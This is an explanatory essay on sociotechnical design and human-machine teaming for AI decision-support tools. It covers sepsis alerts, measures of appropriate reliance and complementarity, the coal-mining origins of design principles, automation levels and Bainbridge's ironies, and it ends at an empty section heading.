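# Sociotechnical design and human-machine teaming for AI decision-support tools: the principles and the evidence

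## What decision-support tools do and what relying on them well means

An AI decision-support tool is software that gives a person a score, an alert or a recommendation for a decision that the person still makes. Doctors, child-protection caseworkers, judges and military commanders use these tools. They can follow or override the advice, and they are accountable for the result. Two bodies of design guidance hold that designing a good tool requires looking beyond the software. In sociotechnical design, designers shape the technology and the organisation of work together. In human-machine teaming, they build the machine to coordinate with people on a shared task in which each depends on the other. Both approaches focus on the human-tool system, meaning the person, the tool and the working arrangements between them, and on the quality of the decisions it produces.

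Three examples show the range of decision-support tools. Many American hospitals run a program that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, every fifteen minutes. When the score passes a threshold, the program alerts staff, and a nurse or doctor decides whether to order tests or start antibiotics. When a screener at a child-protection hotline takes a call about a child who may be at risk, software computes a maltreatment risk score from public records, and the screener decides whether to send an investigator. In a clinic, a large language model (software trained on very large amounts of text) checks the note a clinician has just written and flags a possible mistake, such as a drug that does not fit the diagnosis. The clinician then decides whether to change the plan.

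### Why an accurate tool can leave decisions unimproved

The sepsis alert has the best performance data. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) compared the first and second versions of the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the health-records company Epic Systems. They followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems that had installed the second version. Their main measure was the AUROC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The second version's AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and it was higher than the first version's at every site.

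That is a good model by most standards, but most of its warnings are false because sepsis is rare. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, about 18 in every 1,000 encounters in the analysis involved sepsis. A threshold that catches 60% of cases finds about 11 of those 18, but it also flags 4% of the other 982 patients, or about 39 people. So roughly four in five flagged patients will not develop sepsis.

The performance staff experience is worse than that, because the score keeps updating and they see one alert at a time. Wong and colleagues calculate that a hospital would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that begins within twelve hours. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found the same gap in 31,951 hospitalisations. The model reached 0.86 when judged by each patient's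 highest score, but only 0.62 when each prediction was judged separately.

A correct prediction can also come too late to help, and sometimes the model cannot give one at all. An alert cannot improve a decision that the doctor has already made. Wong and colleagues found that the model's median lead over the first sign of clinical suspicion (an order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture) ranged from 1.4 hours at one site to 7.1 hours at another. During a patient's first hour, the model needs a blood count to give a usable score. At the University of Michigan, the analysis excluded 30% of sepsis encounters because the patient met the sepsis criteria within that hour and no blood count was available. Whether the tool can help in the first hour therefore depends on the hospital's workflow, including how quickly it draws blood.

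These results don't show whether patients did better. Wong and colleagues measured predictions and alert burden, and they state that they did not design the study to measure deaths or other clinical outcomes. The reliability of the human-tool system is how often the final decision is right, which depends on both the tool's reliability (how often its output is right) and what people do with that output.

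### Trust, reliance and how reliance fails

Trust is an attitude towards an adviser, while reliance is the observable behaviour of acting on the advice. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) draws on older research on automation to define trust as the belief that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and they have something to lose. A client may distrust a bank adviser but still follow the advice as the best option available, or trust the adviser in general but reject one recommendation. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) adds that time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect reliance, so trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

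*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a moderate correlation of 0.43 between participants' answers to a trust questionnaire and how often they followed the AI's recommendation. Trust scores therefore account for about 18% of the variation in how often participants followed it. Even a perfect correlation would not show whether they followed good recommendations and rejected bad ones.

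Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring right advice. These terms describe what happened in a case without explaining why it happened.

One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to let a tool's output replace one's own examination of the evidence. It can lead a doctor to treat an infection the patient does not have because an alert fired, or a nurse to rule out sepsis because no alert fired. But at the threshold Wong and colleagues used, four in ten sepsis cases raised no alert beforehand. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, links over-reliance to a belief that the system is superior, and under-reliance to confidence in one's own ability and a general aversion to algorithms.

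Alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore alerts after many false or unimportant ones, can lead people to rely too little on a tool for reasons that have little to do with their opinion of it. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia. Some no longer noticed alerts. Others recognised an alert by its title or colour and closed it unread, and one compared the work to whack-a-mole. A mistake could break the habit for a while, but the habit tended to return. Newton and colleagues conclude that the degree of fatigue varies with the shift, the task and the person. Their small volunteer sample can support that conclusion, but it cannot show how common the problem is.

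Many hospitals look at override rates, and *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* cites rates above 90% for medication alerts. But an override is weak evidence of alert fatigue. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* lists duplicate messages, known exceptions and sound clinical judgment among the reasons clinicians override alerts. If most alerts are false, clinicians who rely on them well would override most of them.

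### Two measures and a worked example

To find out whether people rely on a tool well, a researcher has to know what they would have decided without it. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have each participant judge a case, see the advice and then judge again. They set aside the cases in which the tool merely confirms the first judgment, and define two measures on the rest:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first judgment and right advice in which the person switches to the advice.
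- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a right first judgment and wrong advice in which the person holds to the first judgment.

Take an invented set of 100 yes-or-no decisions, and suppose that the person never changes an answer with which the tool agrees.

| First judgment | Tool's advice | Cases | What the person does | Right final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | Keeps the answer | 60 |
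| Wrong | Right | 20 | Switches in 12 | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | Holds in 7 | 7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Keeps the answer | 0 |

Relative AI reliance is 12/20, or 0.60, and relative self-reliance is 7/10, or 0.70. The person makes 79 right decisions with the tool, compared with 70 for the person alone and 80 for the tool alone. The maximum is 90, because neither the person nor the tool has the right answer in the last ten cases.

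Complementarity means that the human-tool system does better than both the person alone and the tool alone. Here it fails by two decisions, since 79 is below 80 and a tie would not count. A study that compared the person with and without the tool would report a gain of nine decisions, and the gain would be real. It would not reveal that following the tool every time would have gained ten. (Schoeffer and colleagues ask only that the final decisions beat the tool alone. When the tool is the stronger party, as here, the two definitions agree.)

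Reliance can improve without the person and tool together outperforming the tool alone. Suppose that before a redesign of the screen the person had switched to the tool's answer in only 8 of the 20 cases where only the tool was right. The redesign would have raised relative AI reliance from 0.40 to 0.60 and right decisions from 75 to 79, still fewer than the tool gets alone. With self-reliance at 0.70, the person has to switch in at least 14 of the 20 cases to beat the tool. The result also depends on the mix of cases. If the 30 disagreements had been split evenly, with only the tool right in 15 and only the person right in 15, the same reliance rates of 0.60 and 0.70 would have achieved complementarity, with about 79.5 right decisions against 75 for either party alone.

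Schemmer and colleagues observed something close to the first pattern. Their 199 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a text classifier. The researchers selected the reviews so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. One group saw only the classifier's verdict, while the other also saw the words that most influenced it. Relative AI reliance was 30% in the first group and 39% in the second, a difference at the edge of statistical significance, while relative self-reliance barely differed (72% and 69%). Final accuracy was 54% and 56%. Neither group did significantly better than its members had done unaided, so there was no complementarity.

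The two measures can also move in opposite directions, which is a good reason to report both. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people were readier to accept correct advice when the explanation used examples than when it used features of the case. However, people shown examples were less able to resist wrong advice than people who saw no explanation.

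### What agreement rates hide

A raw agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the tool's advice, is easy to collect but measures neither good reliance nor complementarity. In the worked example it is 85%, made up of the 60 cases in which both were right, the 12 good switches, the 3 bad ones, and the 10 shared errors. A second person who switches in 8 of the 20 cases where only the tool is right, and in 7 of the 10 where only the person is right, also agrees with the tool 85% of the time but makes 71 right decisions. A third who switches in 15 of those 20 cases and none of those 10 has the same agreement rate but makes 85 right decisions. All three people switch 15 times, so counting switches does not distinguish them either. Raees and Papangelis found agreement rates in 8 of the 22 studies they examined, and switch counts also in 8.

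Schoeffer and colleagues work out how final accuracy relates to how often people follow a tool's advice in yes-or-no decisions. If a tool is right 70% of the time and a person follows it 70% of the time, final accuracy can be anywhere from 40% to 100%, depending on which recommendations the person follows. Someone who can't tell right advice from wrong would be right 58% of the time on average. Two redesigns can therefore raise accuracy by the same amount even if one makes people follow the tool much more and the other much less.

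Counting errors by type is misleading in a less obvious way, because it can make over-reliance look like the bigger fault even when the person would have done better by always following the tool. This happens in the worked example, where 13 of the 21 wrong decisions match wrong advice and 8 reject right advice. In 10 of those 13, the person was already wrong before the advice arrived. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points to the same contradiction in published research, where human-AI teams often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests too little reliance, while the error counts suggest too much.

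Their solution is to look only at cases where the person and the tool disagree, and to measure how often the person sides with the tool and whether they do so in the right cases. In the example, the person sides with the tool in 15 of 30 disagreements, where 20 would have been ideal. Someone who sided with it 15 times, always in the right cases, would have made 85 correct decisions. The person made 79 out of a possible 90. Of the 11 missed, five came from siding with the tool too seldom and six from choosing the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues suggest a different remedy for each problem. People who misjudge how reliable the tool is may need to see its accuracy record, while people who know the record and still choose badly may need a better display of the evidence or a stronger push to examine it.

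The ceiling of 90 assumes that the cases contain some sign of who is right. Schemmer and colleagues note that if the tool's mistakes follow no pattern, the most accurate policy is always to follow whichever party is better on average, and complementarity is impossible however good the screen is. It is also impossible if the person shares all of the tool's mistakes. If the person still gets 70 of 100 cases right and the tool 80, but the tool's 20 errors all fall among the person's 30, the ceiling drops to 80. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives conditions on this overlap and reports that current models do not naturally meet them on a range of forecasting benchmarks. Prompting the models to err differently from people helped little.

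These measures are harder to apply at work than in an experiment because they require a record of the person's judgment before seeing the advice. Of the three tools above, only the note-checker routinely has such a record, in the clinician's draft. Asking for a first judgment elsewhere changes the workflow, and Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may then cling to their first answer. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of the 22 studies recorded a first judgment, but 20 of the 22 also used lay participants, so these figures are weak evidence about clinicians or caseworkers.

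The measures also require knowing the right answer, which isn't available when the decision is made. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that no one can observe complementarity while a decision is under way. For some decisions, the right answer is never fully known. Wong and colleagues counted a case as sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and given antibiotics, so the standard for judging the tool depended partly on what its users did. A hotline screener who closes a report may never learn what happened to the child.

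## Sociotechnical design: the principles and their record in workplaces

Sociotechnical design grew out of research in British coal mines after the Second World War. In 1951 Eric Trist, a social scientist, and Ken Bamforth, a miner, published a study of how mechanisation had changed the way miners worked together. Both belonged to the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London, whose founders had used group methods to help war-damaged soldiers recover and wanted to use the same methods in industry.

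### The coal-mining studies

Talking About Organizations' *Sociotechnical Systems* describes an older "hand-got" method in which small teams dug coal from short faces, and each team did all of the work itself. Under the mechanised longwall method, a much larger group worked one long face, with a separate set of men for each task. One shift undercut the coal by machine and broke it up with explosives, the next shovelled it onto a conveyor belt, and the third moved the conveyor forward for the next cut. If one shift fell behind, the next had to deal with it.

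Productivity fell despite the new machines, and absence rose despite better pay. Trist and Bamforth thought this happened because mechanisation had broken up the close-knit groups in which miners used to organise their own work. They also saw that this was avoidable. In a passage reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise, Trist recalls that groups of miners at the Haighmoor seam swapped roles and shifts and largely ran their own affairs, with low absence, few accidents and high output. He and Bamforth inferred that those running a mine should look for the best match between the requirements of its technology and the needs of the people using it.

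The clearest measurements came later, in *Alternative Work Organizations*, where Trist, Higgin and colleagues compared two longwall faces in the same seam, at neighbouring pits with the same cutting technology. On the conventional face, 38 men worked in 14 groups, each paid only for its own task. On the composite face, 41 men formed a single team that shared its pay equally, rotated tasks and shifts, and decided for itself who did what.

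| Measure | Conventional face | Composite face |
|---|---|---|
| Main tasks the average man worked at | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| Time spent on work outside the production cycle | 32% | Under 1% |
| Shifts missed through absence | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Cycles behind schedule after the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Output as a share of the face's estimated potential | 78% | 95% |

Most of the lost time on the conventional face went to work that one group had made for another. The fillers, who shovelled the coal, were paid by the ton and had no reason to make the next group's job easier. They often left coal behind, and the men who moved the conveyor had to clear it before they could start. Those men didn't object, because they were paid extra for it. Supervisors spent much of their time bargaining over a price list of 170 items, compared with seven on the composite face.

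The composite face had thicker coal, so the researchers judged each face against its own potential instead of comparing raw tonnage. They compared only one pair of faces, and Trist and colleagues claim to have established the direction of the difference but not its size. The difference could also be due to the pay system, which changed along with the organisation of work, or to the men on the composite face having picked their own team.

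A second comparison, between two composite faces with the same pay agreement, gives a smaller but cleaner result. The men on one face mostly kept to a single main task, while those on the other rotated. The rotating team's output was consistently 2 to 3 percentage points closer to the full amount of coal available. When the work became heavier, one-day absences doubled on the face with fixed tasks and hardly changed on the other.

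### Joint optimisation

Sociotechnical researchers drew the principle of joint optimisation from studies of the mines. It holds that the social and technical parts of a workplace should be designed for the best overall result, rather than each being optimised separately. For a decision-support tool, the technical part includes the model, the alert threshold and the screen. The social part includes who receives an alert, how much time they have and what they are allowed to do about it.

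An example shows why this differs from improving each part in turn. Suppose a hospital can run its sepsis alert at a strict setting, which flags 15 patients a day and catches 60% of cases, or at a sensitive one, which flags 40 and catches 80%. The ward nurses have time to check 15 alerts a day, while a dedicated nurse could check 40. If the ward nurses can't tell which of the 40 alerts matter and check only 15, they will find only 30% of cases (80% × 15/40).

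| Share of sepsis cases found | Ward nurses check alerts | Dedicated nurse checks alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Strict setting | 60% | 60% |
| Sensitive setting | 30% | 80% |

A hospital that starts with the strict setting and the ward nurses gains nothing by hiring the dedicated nurse. If it only switches to the sensitive setting, it does much worse. It gains only by making both changes, so a hospital that tried them one at a time would reject each.

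The only goal in the example is to find sepsis cases. In *Socio-Technical Design*, Mumford describes a movement with wider aims, including more humane and democratic work. She writes that designers should give the social and the technical equal weight whenever possible. That makes "the best result" harder to define, because a change could improve decisions but make the nurses' jobs worse.

### Cherns's principles and Clegg's revision

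In 1976 Albert Cherns, an associate of the Tavistock Institute, turned the institute's research into nine design principles. The table follows Mumford's account of them and applies each to the kinds of tool described earlier.

| Principle | What it means | For a decision-support tool |
|---|---|---|
| Compatibility | The design process matches its aims, so a participative workplace needs a participative design process | The nurses who will answer the alerts help to design the system |
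| Minimal critical specification | Designers specify what is essential and nothing more | The hospital requires a prompt check of every flagged patient, and each ward decides who does it |
| Variance control (Cherns's "sociotechnical criterion") | People correct errors as close as possible to where they arise | The note-checker flags a wrong drug while the clinician is still with the patient |
| Multifunctionality | People have more skills than their daily work requires | Hotline screeners can still assess a call when the score is missing or plainly wrong |
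| Boundary location | Boundaries between groups fall at natural breaks in the work and don't block shared knowledge | An alert stays visible when a patient moves from the emergency department to a ward |
| Information flow | Information goes first to the people who act on it | The ward sees its own false-alarm figures before senior managers do |
| Support congruence | Management and rewards reinforce the behaviour the design needs | Managers don't penalise staff for overriding bad alerts |
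| Design and human values | Jobs are reasonably demanding, with room to learn and make decisions | A caseworker does more than approve scores |
| Incompletion | Design never stops | Staff and developers review the threshold and the workflow after launch |

Cherns revised the list in 1987. The version in 森田 (2007), *ソシオ・テクニカル・デザインの原則の展開と今日的意義*, a Japanese history of the principles, includes two that the 1976 list lacks. Under the first, power and authority, people responsible for a task need control over the resources it takes. The second, transitional organisation, concerns how a workplace gets from the old system to the new one. For a sepsis alert, that would mean planning the changeover and training staff before the alerts go live.

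The addition of power and authority closes a gap in the information principle, which doesn't ensure that the person who receives information can act on it. For example, a hospital could follow the information principle by sending each alert straight to the bedside nurse, even if the nurse then has to find a doctor before anyone can order a blood test.

The psychologist Chris Clegg reworked the principles in 2000 for workplaces that depended on information technology. *Advancing sociotechnical systems theory* (Ang, Sankaran and Liu, 2025) summarises his list as 19 principles in three groups: general ideas about design, the content of a design, and the process of designing. Clegg paid more attention to mental work and to function allocation, which means deciding which parts of a task go to people, to the machine or to both. He also wanted users to be able to understand a system and see its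 problems.

Clegg's other change was to treat design itself as a sociotechnical activity. Designers have values and assumptions, work within organisations, and need time and resources. On this view, a hospital that buys a sepsis model should ask who chose what the model predicts and whether anyone who treats sepsis helped choose it.

### Revisions for AI

Herrmann (2024), in *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI*, starts from a set of eight sociotechnical guidelines that he and other researchers had already drawn up. They had extracted 173 items from 17 papers, grouped them, and then tried to match the groups to 306 problems recorded in 13 cases from fields such as health care and manufacturing. The resulting guidelines cover:

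- visibility of the work and feedback on it
- flexibility in how people do it
- communication between people
- access to the right information
- a balance between effort and benefit
- a fit between demands, skills and the system's features
- efficient division of tasks
- supportive technology

Only one of the 13 cases involved AI. Herrmann therefore reviewed 18 papers on human-centred AI, an approach that tries to keep people in control of AI systems, and used them to revise the eight guidelines. Many of the papers' ideas overlapped with the guidelines. The largest share of the recorded problems, over 20%, concerned visibility, which is close to what AI guidelines call transparency.

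The two traditions differ over who should provide it. Guidelines for human-centred AI mostly assign this to the software, for instance through an explanation on the screen. Herrmann argues that users who don't understand an output should also be able to ask a person, such as a data analyst or an expert in the field. For human control, he prefers temporary interventions that users can easily reverse, because a button that stops the whole system can be dangerous if some of the people who depend on it don't know that it has stopped. He also argues that the people who supervise AI have to benefit enough to balance the effort of supervising it.

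The comparison also exposed a weakness in the sociotechnical approach. Its methods focus more on the people inside the system, such as the hotline screener, than on those outside it, such as the family that the score describes. Herrmann suggests adding a principle that would make fairness to outsiders one of the values of the people who run the system.

In a later handbook chapter, *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026), Herrmann writes that organisations can either restrict themselves to AI that has proved highly reliable or use less reliable AI and arrange the work so that people catch its errors. A hospital that uses a sepsis alert that is usually wrong has chosen less reliable AI, whether or not it has arranged the work so that staff can catch the errors.

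Ang and colleagues go further because they are designing for teams of people and intelligent robots. They argue that the older principles were based on people adapting to a stable machine, whereas an AI-driven robot can also adapt to people. They modify 26 existing principles and add eight, for a total of 34. The additions include adaptive autonomy (shifting control between human and robot as conditions change), limits on mental workload, and ways to deal with unpredictable behaviour.

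Some of this applies only loosely to a tool whose model stays fixed between releases. Ang and colleagues also assume that the robot is a peer in the team, which is disputed. Their version of joint optimisation is more demanding than the original because it requires complementarity. A hospital could find the best possible combination of alert and staffing and still do no better than the tool alone.

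The 34 principles come from a literature review, three years of observing robot-design work, and structured discussions among the three authors. The authors acknowledge that the principles still need extensive practical testing. STS Roundtable's *STS Principles for the temporary sociotechnical system*, a handout for a panel discussion in June 2026, extends 12 of them, including all eight new ones, to human-AI teams, although most of its definitions still refer to robots.

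### The evidence from workplaces before AI

Companies tried sociotechnical redesign on a large scale long before they had AI. Mumford reports that Swedish industry had between 500 and 1,000 work-improvement projects by 1973. At its Kalmar plant, Volvo replaced the assembly line with groups that each assembled an entire car. But few of the 1970s attempts had any long-term success, which Mumford attributes to companies seeing bureaucracy as safer. In Norway, where the experiments generally went well, workers distrusted changes that came from management, and engineers saw some of these changes as a threat to their status.

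That history is better evidence of whether companies kept the redesigns than of whether the redesigns worked. In Italy, for example, managers restored the old system after the economic crisis of 1974, partly to break the unions.

*Assessing the Effectiveness of Sociotechnical Interventions* (Beekun, 1989) combined the results of 17 studies in a meta-analysis. Productivity rose more when the redesign created fully autonomous groups, came with more money for the workers, or took place outside the United States. The finding about money fits the coal comparison, where pay changed along with the organisation.

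Beekun found that redesigns that also changed the technology improved productivity less than those that left it alone, and reduced "escape behaviour", such as absence, by less. Introducing an AI tool is a change of technology, so the gains from the other studies may overstate what a hospital should expect. Redesigning the work around a new tool may still help, since Beekun compared two kinds of redesign, with no group that received new technology without one. Each subgroup was also small, as there were only 17 studies in total.

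Beekun found that the gain in productivity varied nonlinearly with the length of the intervention. He takes this as evidence against the Hawthorne effect, in which people work harder for a while because someone is studying them.

*The Effects of Psychologically Based Intervention Programs on Worker Productivity* (Guzzo, Jette and Katzell, 1985) provides a rough benchmark for the size of such gains. Across studies of 11 types of workplace programme, productivity rose by nearly half a standard deviation on average. If productivity follows a bell curve, that would move a worker from the 50th percentile to about the 68th. However, the effect varied by type of programme, so the average could be far from the effect of sociotechnical redesign.

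Wall, Kemp, Jackson and Clegg ran a more demanding test in *Outcomes of Autonomous Workgroups* (1986), a long-term field experiment that compared self-managing groups with conventionally supervised ones at a British confectionery manufacturer. The self-managing workers became more satisfied with the work itself, and the improvement lasted. The researchers found no clear gain in motivation or individual performance, but the company saved money because it needed fewer supervisors. (The composite coal face had also operated with two shift overseers instead of three.) The researchers did not assign workers to the groups at random, so other differences between the groups may have influenced the results.

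These studies measured output, absence, satisfaction and cost, but not whether people made better decisions. Decisions are harder for a work group to improve on its own. Miners could see at the end of a shift how much coal they had left behind, but hotline screeners may get no such feedback.

### Are the principles too general?

The main objection to the principles is that they are too general to follow or prove wrong. Hardly anyone would argue for specifying more than is essential, but people disagree about what is essential. A hospital might insist on a fixed set of tests after every sepsis alert, while its doctors regard the rule as interference. If a redesign fails, a defender of the principles can always say that the designers didn't really optimise the social and technical parts jointly.

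The principles can also conflict. Herrmann points out that requiring accurate output may conflict with offering users several outputs to choose from. Without an order of priority, a designer can use the 34 principles to justify almost any decision.

Herrmann answers that his guidelines are heuristics, or rules of thumb, because technology changes too quickly for firmer rules. Matching them to 306 real problems shows that they cover the kinds of problems people run into, but not that following them prevents those problems. Vaguer guidelines would have been even easier to match. He also argues, in the 2026 chapter, that no single arrangement suits every organisation. That is a good reason to leave choices open, but designers still need a way to find out whether they chose well.

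Sociotechnical ideas can be made specific enough for data to contradict them. *What To Do When You Cant Have It All* reports a theory of how social and technical features depend on each other, which distinguished higher-performing manufacturers from lower-performing ones. This result is a correlation, and successful companies may simply have more money to spend on organising work well. More than 50 industrial sites in the United States have used software based on the theory.

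The objection is therefore much stronger against the whole list than against a single principle stated as a concrete requirement. Trist and colleagues could not have tested "joint optimisation" on two coal faces, but they could test rotating tasks against fixed ones. A hospital could similarly test the information principle by using the same model and threshold on all wards, but sending alerts to bedside nurses on some and to a central team on others. If patients were treated no sooner on the wards where nurses received the alerts, the principle would have failed in that hospital.

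## Human-machine teaming: the principles and the dispute over them

Sociotechnical design starts from the work group, while human-machine teaming starts from the narrower problem of how a person and a machine should share one task. For decades designers treated this problem as function allocation, or dividing the task between the two, and teaming grew out of dissatisfaction with that approach.

### Fixed lists and levels of automation

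In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues listed what people do better than machines, such as improvising and exercising judgment, and what machines do better than people, such as calculating quickly and repeating a task without tiring. A designer who uses a "Fitts list" assigns each part of the job to whichever does it better. For sepsis, software would compute the risk from the patient's records, and the nurse would watch for signs the records don't contain.

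However, whether the person or the machine does better varies from case to case. A sepsis score may be more accurate than a nurse's estimate for a patient with a full set of blood tests, but nearly useless for someone who arrived ten minutes ago. The list also leaves out how the two share information, such as how the nurse finds out that the score is based on an old reading. In *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, Cummings (2014) wrote that the problem had been familiar for more than 60 years and that researchers had made little progress on it.

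A second approach treats automation as a matter of degree. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a scale of automation. Low on the scale, the machine offers a person several options. Higher up, it acts unless the person vetoes it, and at the top it decides and acts alone. Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens later added four stages of work, each of which a machine can take over to varying degrees.

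| Stage | What the machine takes over | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Gathering and filtering information | Software highlights an abnormal temperature |
| Information analysis | Combining information into an assessment | Software calculates a sepsis risk score |
| Decision selection | Choosing what to do | Software recommends antibiotics |
| Action implementation | Doing it | A pump delivers the drug automatically |

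A decision-support tool can work at any of the first three stages.

Levels and stages describe how much a machine does, but they omit much that matters to its user. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, a report on a journal's special issue, lists two complaints that apply equally to hospitals: levels don't identify who is responsible for the outcome, and they don't address the right design question. Two tools that recommend antibiotics are at the same level even if only one lets the doctor see and correct the blood pressure behind the recommendation.

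### Bainbridge's ironies

Automating part of a task also changes the part that remains. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made this argument about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She described designers who see human operators as unreliable and try to remove them. These designers automate what they can and leave operators the rest, which is an arbitrary collection of tasks with little support.

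Most of the operator's remaining work is watching the machine and taking over when it fails. The skill needed to take over fades without practice, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a beginner again. He also lacks a feel for the current state of the plant. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to develop this feel. He needs more skill than usual when he takes over, because something has already gone wrong.

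Watching the system is no easier, because experiments on vigilance show that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring the operator to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. A deeper problem arises when a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator. The operator then has no good way to check those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

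Bainbridge concludes that operators of the most successful automated systems may need the most training, because they so rarely have to step in. She suggests letting them control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on simulators. She also wants automatic systems to fail obviously, and computers to make decisions by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if that is less efficient.

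Bainbridge's argument applies only partly to decision-support tools. A sepsis alert doesn't take patients away from a nurse, so she keeps practising unless she stops looking for sepsis herself. A hotline that let software close every low-scoring call would be much more like the automated plant Bainbridge described. Screeners would see only the difficult calls, and new screeners would never learn what an ordinary call sounds like. Doctors who use AI during colonoscopies may also lose skill.

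Bainbridge also expects people who follow a computer's advice to react more slowly than people who work out the steps themselves, and to get no practice in thinking the problem through. She cites one study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

### What happens as automation increases

Bainbridge supported her argument with examples, and Onnasch and colleagues (2014) tested its main prediction in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it took over later stages, did more within a stage, or both.

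Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment twice, by degree of automation and by result, treating results as tied unless they differed significantly. They then used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings agreed. Tau is +1 if more automation always goes with a higher result, −1 if it always goes with a lower one, and 0 if there is no consistent relationship. The table gives the average tau across studies. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on and what is likely to happen next.

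| As the degree of automation rises | Studies | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rate it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation improved routine performance but made people worse at coping when the automation failed, as Bainbridge would have predicted. The evidence on workload and situation awareness is weaker. The fall in workload was not statistically significant, and workload rose sharply in two of the 12 studies. Situation awareness fell in five studies, rose in two and did not change in four.

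The researchers found the sharpest trade-off where automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action. In a hospital, this is the step from "this patient's risk is high" to "give antibiotics". In the six experiments that spanned this step, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a failure. The researchers advise keeping people involved in choosing actions wherever recovery from failure is a serious concern. The −0.90 needs caution because the study-by-study results suggest that it comes from only two experiments, both by members of the meta-analysis team.

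A trade-off of this kind doesn't settle which tool to buy, because that depends on how often the tool fails and how bad the failures are. Suppose doctors make the right decision in 85% of cases when a tool shows only a risk score and works properly, and in 75% when it fails. With a tool that recommends a treatment, the figures are 92% and 40%. If all errors are equally serious, the recommending tool gives more right decisions as long as it fails in fewer than one case in six. If an error during a failure does five times as much harm as an ordinary one, the recommending tool is better only if it fails in fewer than about one case in 26. (These numbers are invented, and a hospital would seldom know its own.)

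The experiments also differ from hospital work in the kind of failure they studied. They measured what happened when a system broke down completely and people had to do the task by hand. A sepsis model rarely stops working altogether; it more often gives a wrong score that looks like any other. The meta-analysis counted following wrong advice as a sign of poor situation awareness, and its results for situation awareness were mixed. All but four of the studies used students, although the pattern was no different among the experts.

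Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the meta-analysis chose its studies reasonably but doubt that such data can predict performance in a complex workplace. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways no one can deduce in advance, so researchers should study them directly and draw design principles from what they find. On that view, a hospital can treat the meta-analysis as a warning about a risk but not as a forecast of what will happen on its wards.

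### The ten challenges

The experiments varied how much the machine did. Advocates of teaming argue that designers should pay more attention to how the person and the machine coordinate. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, start from what people need in order to work together. They must agree to cooperate, be able to predict and redirect one another, and maintain "common ground", the knowledge and assumptions they share. The paper turns this into ten challenges for designers. A machine that met them all would:

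1. honour a "Basic Compact", an often unspoken agreement to work towards shared goals and to warn the others if it can't continue
2. model what the other participants intend and whether they are having trouble
3. act predictably, and predict what others will do
4. accept direction
5. make its status and intentions obvious
6. interpret other people's signals
7. negotiate goals when the situation changes
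8. treat plans as provisional and open to discussion
9. help direct attention to what matters
10. help keep down the effort of coordinating

Two of the paper's examples show what goes wrong without this. During an army exercise, an important event appeared on a shared display. The commander phoned a member of his staff to make sure he had noticed it, because the display didn't show who had seen it. On an aircraft with ice on one wing, the autopilot can silently correct for the imbalance until it reaches its limit, and then the crew has to take over without warning.

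The usual remedy is an alarm that sounds when a value crosses a threshold. Klein and colleagues object that a fixed threshold ignores context, so the alarm tends to sound too early and too often, or too late. The sepsis alert has both faults.

The challenges also conflict with one another. A machine that adapts to its user may become less predictable, and the user may then hesitate to adapt to it. In 2004, Klein and colleagues doubted that any existing or foreseeable machine could fully enter into a Basic Compact. At best, they imagined a team member like a small child or a novice, who takes things literally and misses nuance. A clinician can now question a language model in ordinary words, which helps with signals and explanations, but a program that produces a sepsis score is still far from meeting most of the challenges.

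### Coactive design

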